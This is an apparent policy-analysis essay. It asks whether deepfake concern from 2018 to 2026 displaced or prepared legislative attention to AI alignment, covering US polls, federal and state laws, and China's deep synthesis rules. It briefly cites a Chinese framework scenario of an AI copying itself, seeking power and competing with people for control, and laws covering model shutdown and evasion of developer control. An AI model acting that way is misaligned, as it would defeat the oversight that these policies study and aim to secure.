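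Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The researcher identified copyright as the only possible case of distraction, and noted that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. But interest in "AI ethics" also fell slightly in the same data.

The researcher, whose own work was closer to the side worried about extinction, conceded that the model was inaccurate because it probably left out other common causes. The researcher also called each kind of evidence weak on its own. Like Hoes and Gilardi's study, the analysis tested only whether concern about extinction distracts from present harms. It is useful here mainly for its method, which someone could apply to searches for deepfakes and for alignment between 2017 and 2020.

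### What Americans worried about in 2018

In the one good survey from the first year of the alarm, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each person saw five of the problems, chosen at random, then judged how likely each was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated its importance from 0 to 3. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, published the report in 2019.

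| Problem | Likelihood in the US | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 67% | 2.62 |
| Cyberattacks | 66% | 2.59 |
| Surveillance | 69% | 2.56 |
| Value alignment | 60% | 2.55 |
| Digital manipulation | 69% | 2.53 |
| Critical AI systems failure | 55% | 2.47 |

"Digital manipulation", the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online, was among the four problems that GovAI listed as most pressing. Zhang and Dafoe noted that the media were covering all four widely at the time. Respondents thought value alignment was less likely than fake content to affect many people, but they considered it just as important, so attention to deepfakes had evidently not led the public to dismiss alignment.

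The survey can't rule out a smaller effect, because nobody had asked the same questions before deepfakes appeared. The wording of the questions also matters. The alignment question mentioned machines that might physically harm people, which sounds like an industrial accident. The question on critical failures described accidents that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, and respondents rated this the least important of the 13 problems. Zhang and Dafoe explain this by saying that people gave lower ratings to disasters they thought improbable. Respondents were also judging problems that the survey had just described to them. Far fewer would have brought up alignment unprompted, and a member of Congress in 2018 was unlikely to hear about it from voters.

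### Rating dangers and ranking them

Surveys since then give very different impressions depending on whether people could express worry about every risk or had to choose between them. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI might threaten human survival. When they had to choose which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

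This is the closest any recent poll comes to setting misuse against misalignment. The two answers, 52% and 73%, add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of the public ranked misuse first and was also concerned about survival. Some of them may have had in mind a threat to survival that comes from misuse, such as an engineered disease. But people who put misuse first can still fear something worse. The following week, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

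Comparisons that involve fake media are less exact. A YouGov poll found 84 percent of Americans concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 41 percent concerned that a technology would end the human race, but its questions covered technology of every kind. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that misinformation was the most common concern, with 86 percent at least somewhat concerned, compared with 82 percent for job losses and 81 percent for bias. Verasight asked about misinformation "in AI output", which describes the press officer's false report at least as well as it describes a deepfake. A poll worded this way can count worry about a system's own errors as worry about fakes. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on how pollsters frame the question, whom they ask and when.

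Worries about different AI risks seem to rise together. YouGov found more Americans concerned about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March, and slightly more who were very concerned about particular effects of AI. According to the Pew Research Center, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life grew from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026. These increases are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the displacement view, in which one worry can grow only if another shrinks. They are not good evidence that one worry increases another, because more capable AI could have increased each worry separately.

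Experts' concern is also divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, asked 272 specialists which three of 24 areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 percent, followed by disinformation and influence with 22.1 percent and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 percent. If deepfakes once focused specialists' attention on a single kind of danger, they no longer do.

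Campaigners have tested which warnings about AI move people to act by making them choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The test did not include deepfakes. Because people had to choose between messages, the results show which ones they preferred, but not whether hearing about jobs makes anyone care less about extinction.

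Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for a foundation that wants to mobilise the public, propose using the popular worries to build demand for rules that would reduce the larger risks. This strategy applies the preparation view to campaigning. It depends on people recruited through worry about jobs or children going on to support rules against loss of control, which they did not test.

### A survey response and a legislator's calendar

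A person filling in a survey can be very concerned about everything, but a committee chairman who holds a hearing on deepfakes can't use that time for alignment, even if he is worried about both. Deepfakes could therefore have displaced alignment in Congress even if the survey results are right about the public. The public might also have lost interest in alignment while a few well-informed staff members kept working on it.

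Public worry affects policy more when people rank the issue highly. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public ranks an issue low, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. In their own June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI still ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. It is very unlikely to have ranked higher in 2018. The judgment of a small number of members, aides and witnesses probably decided the matter then, and none of these surveys sampled them.

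*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but as leaving open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who helped study the election deepfakes of 2024, used to make the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks it has failed both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that lobby for policy, because the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order. This is an informed observer's impression of the years after 2022, when both camps were organised, whereas in 2018 alignment had hardly any lobby in Washington.

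Political scientists have methods for studying how issues compete for a legislature's time, but nobody seems to have applied them to deepfakes and alignment. An experiment could give legislative aides a short briefing on deepfakes, misaligned AI or an unrelated subject, then ask each aide to divide ten hearing days among a dozen topics. It would support displacement if aides briefed on deepfakes gave less time to loss of control than those briefed on the unrelated subject, and the preparation view if they gave it more. If they took the days for deepfakes from topics like highways and farm policy instead, the two AI risks would not be competing. Repeating the exercise some weeks later would show whether the effect lasts. Aides who know little about AI should be analyzed separately, because they most resemble the aides of 2018.

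The best evidence of what happened would be in the committees' papers. Staff of the two House subcommittees that held the June 2018 hearing on artificial general intelligence must have chosen the topic and the witnesses. Their memos and calendars might show whether anyone proposed a second hearing, and whether deepfakes affected the decision. A historian would have to allow for that November's election, which changed control of the House in January 2019 and brought in new chairs with their own priorities.

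## What the United States legislated, 2018 to 2026

From 2018 to 2020, members of Congress introduced several bills against deepfake forgers. Congress passed none of them and instead ordered federal agencies to study deepfakes. One of the laws ordering these studies also required work on the safety of AI in general. State legislatures were quicker to punish forgers, and in 2025 California and New York enacted the country's first laws on catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

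### Bills against forgers

Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska, introduced the first federal bill on deepfakes on December 21, 2018, a year after Cole's article. His *Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act of 2018* would have made it a crime to create or knowingly distribute a deepfake to further another crime or a civil wrong such as defamation. The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison, or ten if the deepfake was likely to lead to violence or affect government proceedings such as an election.

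Sasse's definition of a deepfake covered any recording, however it was made or altered, that a reasonable observer would wrongly take for an authentic record of what a person said or did. It did not mention AI, so an editor with ordinary software could have broken this law. Some lawmakers who wrote early "AI legislation" were therefore legislating about forgery, and may never have thought of themselves as choosing one AI risk over another.

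The bill attracted little notice and expired at the end of the year, according to Axios' *Lawmakers plunge into "deepfake" war* (2019). Experts disagreed about its flaws. Danielle Citron thought it would expose platforms to so much liability that they might delete anything users reported. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who led a group for victims of online abuse, thought it would be nearly impossible to prove that a platform knew a video was fake. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation worried about parody and doubted that Congress should make malicious deepfakes a federal crime.

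Axios also reported that Adam Schiff and Senator Mark Warner had invited legal scholars to brief their staff on deepfakes. Such briefings would take up staff time, as the displacement view assumes, but nothing indicates that these aides would otherwise have spent that time on alignment.

In June 2019 Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which would have required anyone who made a deepfake to watermark it. According to O'Connor's *With Lull in Deepfake Legislation, Questions Loom Large as Ever*, makers of unmarked fakes would have faced civil penalties of $150,000 per image, and criminal penalties if the content was sexual. Critics thought a compulsory watermark would spoil political satire. The bill stalled in committee, and Clarke reintroduced it in 2021 and September 2023.

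The *Deepfake Report Act of 2019* was much less demanding. It would have required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report every year on how people made, used and detected digital forgeries. LegiScan lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on October 24, 2019, but it died in a House subcommittee. Three of its sponsors, Rob Portman, Martin Heinrich and Brian Schatz, had introduced a bill on AI research and standards that May, so they were interested in AI generally as well as in deepfakes.

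### Study orders in the defense acts

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and members attach provisions to it that might never pass alone. The act for fiscal 2020, signed on December 20, 2019, contained the first federal law on deepfakes. WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*, a law firm's client alert, sets out its three parts, all of which fell to the Director of National Intelligence:

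- a report within 180 days on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, with assessments of China and Russia in particular;
- a notice to Congress whenever there was credible intelligence that foreigners were aiming deepfakes at American elections;
- a competition, with up to $5 million in prizes, for software that detects deepfakes.

The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 became law on January 1, 2021, over President Trump's veto. Portman and Schatz had proposed adding their stalled bill to it, as Defense One reported in *Deepfake Threats Would Get Annual DHS Look Under Proposed Law*, and a version became section 9004. The first act had covered only foreign threats to national security, but the new section also required DHS to study fraud and harm to vulnerable people. Matthew Ferraro, a WilmerHale lawyer and former intelligence officer, welcomed the broader scope in The Hill's *Congress's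 deepening interest in deepfakes*. Section 589F of the same act ordered the Pentagon to study deepfakes of service members and their families. A swindler had recently used deepfakes to pose as an admiral and take almost $300,000 from a widow in California.

The *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* (2020), or IOGAN Act, became law on December 23, 2020. It directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to support research on detecting fakes, watermarking media and teaching the public to recognise manipulation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to support research on the standards such tools would need. The heads of both agencies had a year to report on whether they could work with companies on detection.

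| Provision | Who had to act | What it required | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 act, section 5709 | Director of National Intelligence | A report, yearly updates, and notices about elections | The report was due to two committees, not the public; Congress repealed the updates in December 2022 |
| Fiscal 2020 act, section 5724 | Director of National Intelligence | A prize competition | Unclear whether anyone won |
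| Fiscal 2021 act, section 9004 | DHS | A yearly report, the first due by January 2022 | DHS published a 99-page report on the subject in January 2025 |
| Fiscal 2021 act, section 589F | Secretary of Defense | A study of deepfakes of service members | Outcome unclear |
| IOGAN Act | NSF and NIST | Research, standards work and a joint report | NIST tested detectors and drafted guidance in 2024; the joint report does not seem to be public |

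Even where work followed a statute, the statute may not have caused it. NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* presents the agency's draft guidance of April 2024 as a response to an executive order and does not mention the IOGAN Act. *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (Guan, Zhang and Horan, 2024) presents NIST staff's evaluation of detectors, but by then deepfake fraud was common enough to justify such work on its own. In April 2023 the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* still listed, as a question for Congress, whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies knew enough about foreign deepfakes, even though the 2019 act had ordered a report on that subject.

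The 2025 DHS report, *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*, is the best example here of a study of deepfakes that widened to other AI risks. *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries* (Edwards, 2025) lists milestones toward artificial general intelligence among the report's eight main topics. Edwards does not say whether DHS wrote the report to satisfy section 9004, though it covers much of what that section required. By 2025, however, few people wrote about generative AI at length without mentioning artificial general intelligence, so the report may have included the topic for reasons unrelated to deepfakes.

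These provisions required little work from agencies. A yearly report occupies a few officials for part of the year, and officials who study Russian forgeries would seldom have been candidates to work on alignment. Because the work was so limited, the study orders also gave agencies only modest practice, especially where Congress did not follow up.

### AI safety in the same law

The AI provisions in the fiscal 2021 act went well beyond deepfakes. Division E, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, was a 63-page plan to coordinate federal work on "trustworthy" AI. CNAS (2020), a defence think tank, called it the closest thing to a national AI strategy that Congress had formally endorsed.

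Section 5301, now part of the U.S. Code, made AI standards part of NIST's mission. It required the agency to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems and to define safety, robustness and other aspects of trustworthiness. It also allowed NIST to support research on safety and robustness, including "assurance, verification, validation, security, control", and on systems' ability to withstand unexpected inputs. NIST published the framework in January 2023, about when the act called for it.

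Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025, for a total of about $391 million over five years. The IOGAN Act authorised no sum, and the deepfake prize was capped at $5 million. These figures are ceilings on what Congress may later provide, so they measure its intentions better than its spending. Those intentions are hard to reconcile with the idea that deepfakes had displaced general AI safety in Congress by the end of 2020.

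Section 5301 was less reassuring about alignment, because "safety" there mostly meant reliability, or whether a system works as specified and keeps working when conditions change. It had nothing as specific as the "goal misspecification" in the 2016 federal research plan. The section covered testing the press officer's program for accuracy, but it did not require NIST to examine whether a system's goals were the right ones. It required NIST to develop the framework but provided only that NIST "may" support safety research.

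A shared bill also does not prove that one concern helped the other. A defense act contains hundreds of unrelated provisions, and the people who negotiated Division E may never have met the people who negotiated section 9004. The act does show that Congress was able to address both concerns in the same month.

### Counting the bills

Comparing the number of deepfake bills with the number of bills on accidents, loss of control or advanced AI should give a rough measure of legislators' priorities. The result depends heavily on the search terms, because legislators have no settled vocabulary for either subject. Section 9004 is entirely about deepfakes, but it uses "digital content forgery" and never "deepfake". Sasse wrote "deep fake" as two words, as did the Texas legislature. A search for "loss of control" would miss section 5301, which uses "trustworthy", "robustness" and "control". A search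 for "safety" alone would find thousands of bills about cars and food.

The published counts mostly describe which bills they include, without listing search terms.

| Count | What it covers | Deepfakes | Safety of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSA, February 2024 | 407 state AI bills | Nearly half | No figure |
| MultiState, 2025 session | 1,080 state AI bills | 301, or 28% | No figure |
| MultiState, all of 2025 | 144 state AI laws | 67, or 47% | Two prominent laws |
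| Future of Privacy Forum, 2025 | 210 state bills affecting industry | Mostly excluded | 2.9% on frontier or foundation models, 5.4% on "AI safety" |
| National Conference of State Legislatures, 2025 | 1,033 state AI bills | No category | No category |

BSA, a software industry group, gave its figures to Axios for *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024). MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, published its figures in *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) and a year-end review, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The firm counted 68 deepfake laws before the year ended and 67 afterwards, so even one tracker's categories can shift.

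Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, give the Future of Privacy Forum's much smaller count. They wanted bills that would create duties for companies, so they left out election bills and changes to criminal law, which include most deepfake bills. The remaining bills mainly concerned automated decisions, government use, employment and health care. The two categories closest to advanced AI make up at most 8.3 percent of the count combined, and some bills may belong to both. Their "AI safety" category includes bills on publishing safety protocols and protecting whistleblowers, and a bill in it need not concern a system with the wrong goals.

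MultiState's figures alone could support the claim that deepfakes dominated state AI policy, while relying only on Gluck and colleagues could make them look like a side issue. The third scheme, which Gluck and colleagues also reproduce, splits deepfakes among elections, child sexual abuse material, criminal use and provenance. Those four categories make up about 18 percent of the bills, including some that have nothing to do with deepfakes. *Deepfakes and the Law* puts the total since 2019 at more than 400 bills. BSA's and MultiState's figures for parts of 2024 and 2025 come to about 500, so the lower count probably used narrower terms or stopped earlier.

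Bills on catastrophic risk or loss of control were a small minority in all these counts. The counts do not show that deepfakes caused this share to fall. Most of the growth in AI bills came after ChatGPT, with BSA's total rising from 67 to 407 in a single year. Bills on advanced AI made up almost none of the total before then, so their share could hardly have fallen.

There are fewer figures for Congress. In mid-2020, Ferraro told Defense One that about five bills focused on deepfakes were pending there and that nine states had bills too. Nobody seems to have published a matching count of federal bills on loss of control for each Congress since 2017. Researchers could easily make one by searching the full text of bills for two lists of terms, publishing the lists, and reading every result. The deepfake list would need "deepfake", "deep fake", "synthetic media", "machine-manipulated media"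 and "digital content forgery". The loss-of-control list would need "loss of control", "catastrophic risk", "frontier model", "artificial general intelligence" and "AI safety", plus terms such as "robustness" in bills already about AI.

### California

California is the closest thing to a fair comparison, because the same legislature and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, dealt with both subjects.

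| Year | Deepfakes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | No law | Legislature endorses the Asilomar principles, which bind nobody |
| 2019 | Two laws, on elections and pornography | No law |
| 2024 | Laws on election fakes, sexual fakes and labelling | Legislature passes SB 1047; Newsom vetoes it |
| 2025 | Bills on digital replicas and labelling reach Newsom | SB 53 becomes law |

California's 2019 laws let victims of deepfake pornography sue. They also let candidates sue anyone who maliciously distributed an unlabelled deepfake of them within 60 days of an election. Newsom signed the legislation even though the American Civil Liberties Union had asked him to veto it on free-speech grounds. Virginia had already made it a crime that July to distribute deepfake pornography without consent, and in September Texas had banned deepfake videos meant to influence an election within 30 days of the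 vote.

In September 2024 Newsom signed another group of deepfake bills. The three he signed on the 17th dealt with elections and included a ban on distributing deceptive content about candidates and a requirement that large platforms remove or label it. Two days later he signed bills on sexual deepfakes and on marking AI-generated media. On the 29th he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. The bill therefore covered misuse and at least some misalignment.

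Newsom's reasons for the veto, as given in his message, were unrelated to deepfakes. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it should have taken into account whether people used a system in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

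The veto message does mention deepfakes, in a list of current risks on which the legislature had sent Newsom bills that year. Those bills may have made the veto easier, because he could reject SB 1047 and still present himself as a governor who regulated AI. This is the best evidence for displacement in the California record. But the list also included privacy, infrastructure and jobs, so he would have had plenty to cite without deepfakes. The legislature also passed SB 1047 in the same session as the deepfake bills, so the time it spent on deepfakes did not stop it from passing a bill on catastrophic risk.

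Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice on advanced models, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill that drew on their report. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they follow safety standards. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user.

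The rule on internal use addresses harm done before a model leaves the company, which staged release could not address. The rule also owes little to deepfake law. The 2019 statutes gave victims a right to sue forgers, while SB 53 requires developers to publish and report safety information. Assemblyman Marc Berman wrote both 2019 laws, and Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. The different sponsors and the lack of much shared text fit the separate-tracks view.

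Six years passed between California's first deepfake laws and SB 53, mostly because in 2019 no company had trained a model large or expensive enough for either of Wiener's bills to cover. A veto caused one year of the delay.

### New York and Congress in 2025

New York followed a similar course. In November 2020 it banned some sexual deepfakes and gave the heirs of dead performers rights over digital replicas. In 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety plans and any safety incidents. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the bill with SB 1047 because both set rules for developing such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

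CyberScoop's *Deepfake laws emerge as harassment, security threats come into focus* reports that California, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia had deepfake laws by early 2021. California and New York later passed the first laws on catastrophic risk, which is evidence against the idea that early deepfake laws used up a legislature's willingness to deal with AI. It doesn't show that deepfakes helped the later laws pass, because both states are large, have many AI companies or investors, and pass many laws on most subjects.

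Congress remained more willing to act on deepfakes than on other AI issues. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House had passed 409 to 2. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement that took effect a year later. Its lead sponsor, Ted Cruz, had chaired the Senate's first hearing on AI in 2016. Later in 2025, MultiState described the act as the only major federal law specifically about AI.

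Two days after the signing, Dick Durbin and a group of senators from both parties introduced the *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025*, which would let victims sue. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was one of its sponsors. That September, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing, including tests for loss of control. Hawley evidently did not have to choose between addressing deepfakes and addressing the risks of advanced AI, although sponsoring a bill takes far less effort than getting it passed.

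### Why deepfake bills pass more easily

Legislators may have passed more laws on deepfakes than on catastrophic risk simply because victims could testify for deepfake bills and few people would defend the culprits. Catastrophic risk has no victims yet, and bills to address it impose costs on companies that can afford lobbyists. MultiState calls deepfakes, particularly sexual ones, "an easy target for state lawmakers".

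Its figures fit that description. States enacted 68 of the 301 deepfake bills in the 2025 session, or 23 percent. Fewer than 11 percent of all 1,080 AI bills became law, so the rate for bills on other subjects was at most about 6 percent. States also enacted 13 of the 64 bills on state agencies' own use of AI, or 20 percent, even though supporters of those bills could seldom call a victim to testify. Weak opposition may therefore have mattered more than sympathetic witnesses.

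Comparing laws on sexual and political deepfakes is a better test of whether early attention determined what legislators did. The press of 2018 and 2019 and the early policy scenarios gave most weight to politics, but states adopted more laws on sexual deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 deepfake laws that states adopted by July 10, 2025, of which 42 dealt with sexual content and only 8 with political communications. The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes had risen from 32 to 45 since January.

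An odd-numbered year exaggerates the difference, because states tend to pass election laws before an election. But even at the height of the 2024 campaign, *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) counted only nineteen states with laws on AI in political campaigns. Free speech advocates also organised against political deepfake laws, and a federal judge blocked one of California's 2024 election laws, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Sexual deepfakes, which had identifiable victims and few defenders, led to more laws despite getting less of the early attention.

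This also limits what Raza's study of detection research can show about politics. Researchers kept working on public figures' faces, but state legislators moved to intimate imagery. The early framing therefore did not determine which deepfakes they legislated on, so it is unlikely to have determined how they thought about AI risk as a whole.

Bills on advanced AI met a different kind of opposition. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi, the victim of the best-known cheapfake of 2019. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. After the RAISE Act passed, a campaign group with money from AI investors and executives announced that it would spend against Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, who was running for Congress. Gluck and colleagues found that other broad AI bills in 2025 also met resistance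 from industry and free-market groups, and that sponsors often cut them back to disclosure rules to get them passed. SB 53 fits this pattern, since it replaced SB 1047's shutdown requirement and duty of care with publication and reporting requirements.

Lobbying cannot explain the years before 2023, when nobody had drafted a frontier safety bill for companies to oppose. The more likely causes in that period are that AI systems were weak and that alignment had hardly any advocates in legislatures. The ease of passing deepfake laws does not rule out displacement, because a legislator under pressure to act on AI might vote for the easy bill and feel that the job was done. A researcher could test this by comparing legislators who had just passed a deepfake law with similar colleagues who had not, to see which group was more willing to support a bill on advanced AI.

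Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Federal law includes a criminal statute on intimate deepfakes and a set of study orders, but nothing comparable to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The new committee chairs can schedule hearings on deepfakes or advanced AI. Any bill will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act after the House passed it almost unanimously, but a bill that binds developers of advanced AI is unlikely to reach him with as much support.

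## What became of deepfake rules in China and the European Union

While Congress was ordering studies of deepfakes, China was writing binding rules for them, and it later reused parts of those rules to govern chatbots. China is therefore the best example in support of the preparation view. The European Union's requirement to disclose deepfakes began as one clause in a much larger law, and its requirements for the most powerful models have a different origin.

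### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced the terms and requirements of the finished Chinese rules back to the events and people behind them. Sheehan is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He drew on state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised on the drafts.

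Alarm over deepfakes began in China more than a year after it did in the United States. Communist Party newspapers were already attacking another AI product, the news app Toutiao, in 2017. Its algorithm chose stories to suit each reader, so the Party could no longer hold an editor responsible for what people saw first. Deepfakes reached a wide public in February 2019, when a user known as Face Change Bro put the actress Yang Mi's face on another actress in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and within two days he removed it and apologised.

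Chinese journalists took much of their material on deepfakes from the United States. State media first mentioned the subject in August 2018, in an article about DARPA's detection research, and later coverage cited American think tanks and BuzzFeed's fake Obama video.

Officials then acted in several steps:

- **April 2019:** A subcommittee of the legislature announces changes to the civil code that forbid using information technology to fabricate a person's likeness.
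- **November 2019:** The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, bans the use of deep learning to spread fake news and requires labels on false audio and video. Zao, a face-swapping app, had topped Apple's Chinese download chart that August.
- **January 2020:** An industry committee working for the CAC starts collecting examples of software that makes or detects deepfakes.
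- **December 2020:** The party's Central Committee names deepfakes and recommendation algorithms among the subjects that need new law by 2025.
- **January 2022:** The CAC publishes draft rules on "deep synthesis".
- **November 25, 2022:** The CAC and two ministries sign the final rules, which take effect on January 10, 2023.

The change of name came from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and large video and games businesses, and had reason to fear harsh rules on AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all such content and gave it an undeserved stigma. It proposed "deep synthesis", a term state media had never used, and described the technology's benefits for entertainment, education and health care. The Central Committee still used "deepfakes" that December. The CAC had adopted Tencent's term by its draft of January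 2022, which Rogier Creemers translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022).

The new term was also much broader. The Chinese central government's final text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), applies to face swaps and cloned voices, but also to music, image restoration, virtual scenes and question-and-answer dialogue. Sheehan suspects that Tencent's report partly backfired, because its long list of good uses gave regulators more to regulate. He acknowledges that they may have wanted broad rules anyway, and it remains unclear how the term got into the draft. Tencent's influence on the name is therefore more certain than its influence on the scope. The rules, which began with face swaps, already covered chatbots on paper when OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after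 the signing.

### The registry, the assessments and the labels

The algorithm registry has mattered most since then, but the CAC created it in its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, not in response to deepfakes. Those rules grew out of the dispute over Toutiao. The legal scholar Liu Deliang had called for a registry in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the drafting, an expert pointed the CAC to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

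A company must file with the registry within ten working days of launching a service if its algorithm has "public opinion properties" or could mobilise people. The company describes the algorithm, lists its training datasets, says whether they contain faces or other biometric data, and uploads a security self-assessment. The public sees only a short version of the filing. The deep synthesis rules extended this duty to makers of synthetic media and to the firms that supply their technology.

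The rules also require a security assessment of any tool that edits faces or voices, or that generates content touching on national security or "the nation's image". A company can do the assessment itself or hire a professional body. The Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety, so the name alone doesn't tell an English reader which kind of danger an assessment covers. Under these rules, the dangers were mostly forged identities and forbidden content.

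The rules require two kinds of label. Every generated or edited item must carry a mark that does not interfere with its use. Items that could mislead the public, such as face swaps or cloned voices, also need a conspicuous label. Nobody may remove either one. Companies must also check users' real identities, review what they type and what the system produces, and tell them to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

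ChatGPT made the CAC think these rules were not enough. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that labels suit fake video better than a chatbot's text, and that the rules covered only services provided over the internet. The CAC published a draft of new rules in April 2023, and seven agencies issued the final version that July as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Chinese central government, 2023).

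| Tool | Where it began | Deep synthesis rules, 2022 | Generative AI measures, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms | Extended to synthetic media and its technical suppliers | Reused, by reference to the 2021 rules |
| Security assessment | Probably a 2018 CAC document on internet services | Required for face and voice tools, and for sensitive content | Required for services that could sway public opinion |
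| Marks and labels | 2019 rules on audio and video | Two layers, with a ban on removal | Reused, by reference to the deep synthesis rules |

Of the three tools, only labelling passed directly from the deepfake rules into the 2023 measures. For the registry, the measures refer companies to the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The preparation view still predicts this kind of borrowing, which is easier to document than anything in the United States because one regulation cites the other.

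The registry also came to work much like a licence. Officially it only records information, but in 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance of a filing until a model satisfied them. To be accepted under a draft standard from that October, a model would have to answer acceptably on more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts, such as those about politics, and objectionable material would have to make up less than 4 percent of each of its training datasets. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

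Some of the people who worked on deepfakes also went on to work on broader AI risks. Shi Lin, a director at a government think tank, led the industry committee that worked on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms from 2019. In September 2023, the industry alliance behind that committee founded another on AI safety and security, also led by Shi. Within three months, the new committee had previewed a framework for managing AI risks. Few other cases match the preparation view's prediction about people so closely, though Shi's earlier committee had worked on recommendation algorithms as much as on deepfakes.

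China would probably have regulated chatbots quickly even without deepfakes. The dispute over Toutiao would still have produced the registry, and the CAC would still have wanted to control what chatbots wrote about politics. Deepfakes led regulators to create a labelling system and a broad definition of AI-generated content, and gave them some practice at dealing with the companies that make it.

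### Whether these tools have reached loss of control

All three tools were designed to deal with content. Even the 2023 draft tests were about forbidden content, so a system could pass them while pursuing the wrong goal.

The 2023 measures contain one provision that would help the press officer who received a false report on four hundred articles. It requires companies to take "effective measures" to make their systems' output more accurate and reliable. The April draft went further and required output to be "true and accurate", which no chatbot could guarantee. Neither the final requirement nor the draft one came from the deepfake rules.

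Chinese regulators have discussed loss of control over AI since 2024, mainly in guidance from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. The committee's first guidance document, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), included a scenario in which a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

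A second version followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that this version recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and human control over final decisions at critical stages. The second version also covered weapons of mass destruction, job losses and the misuse of models that anyone can download.

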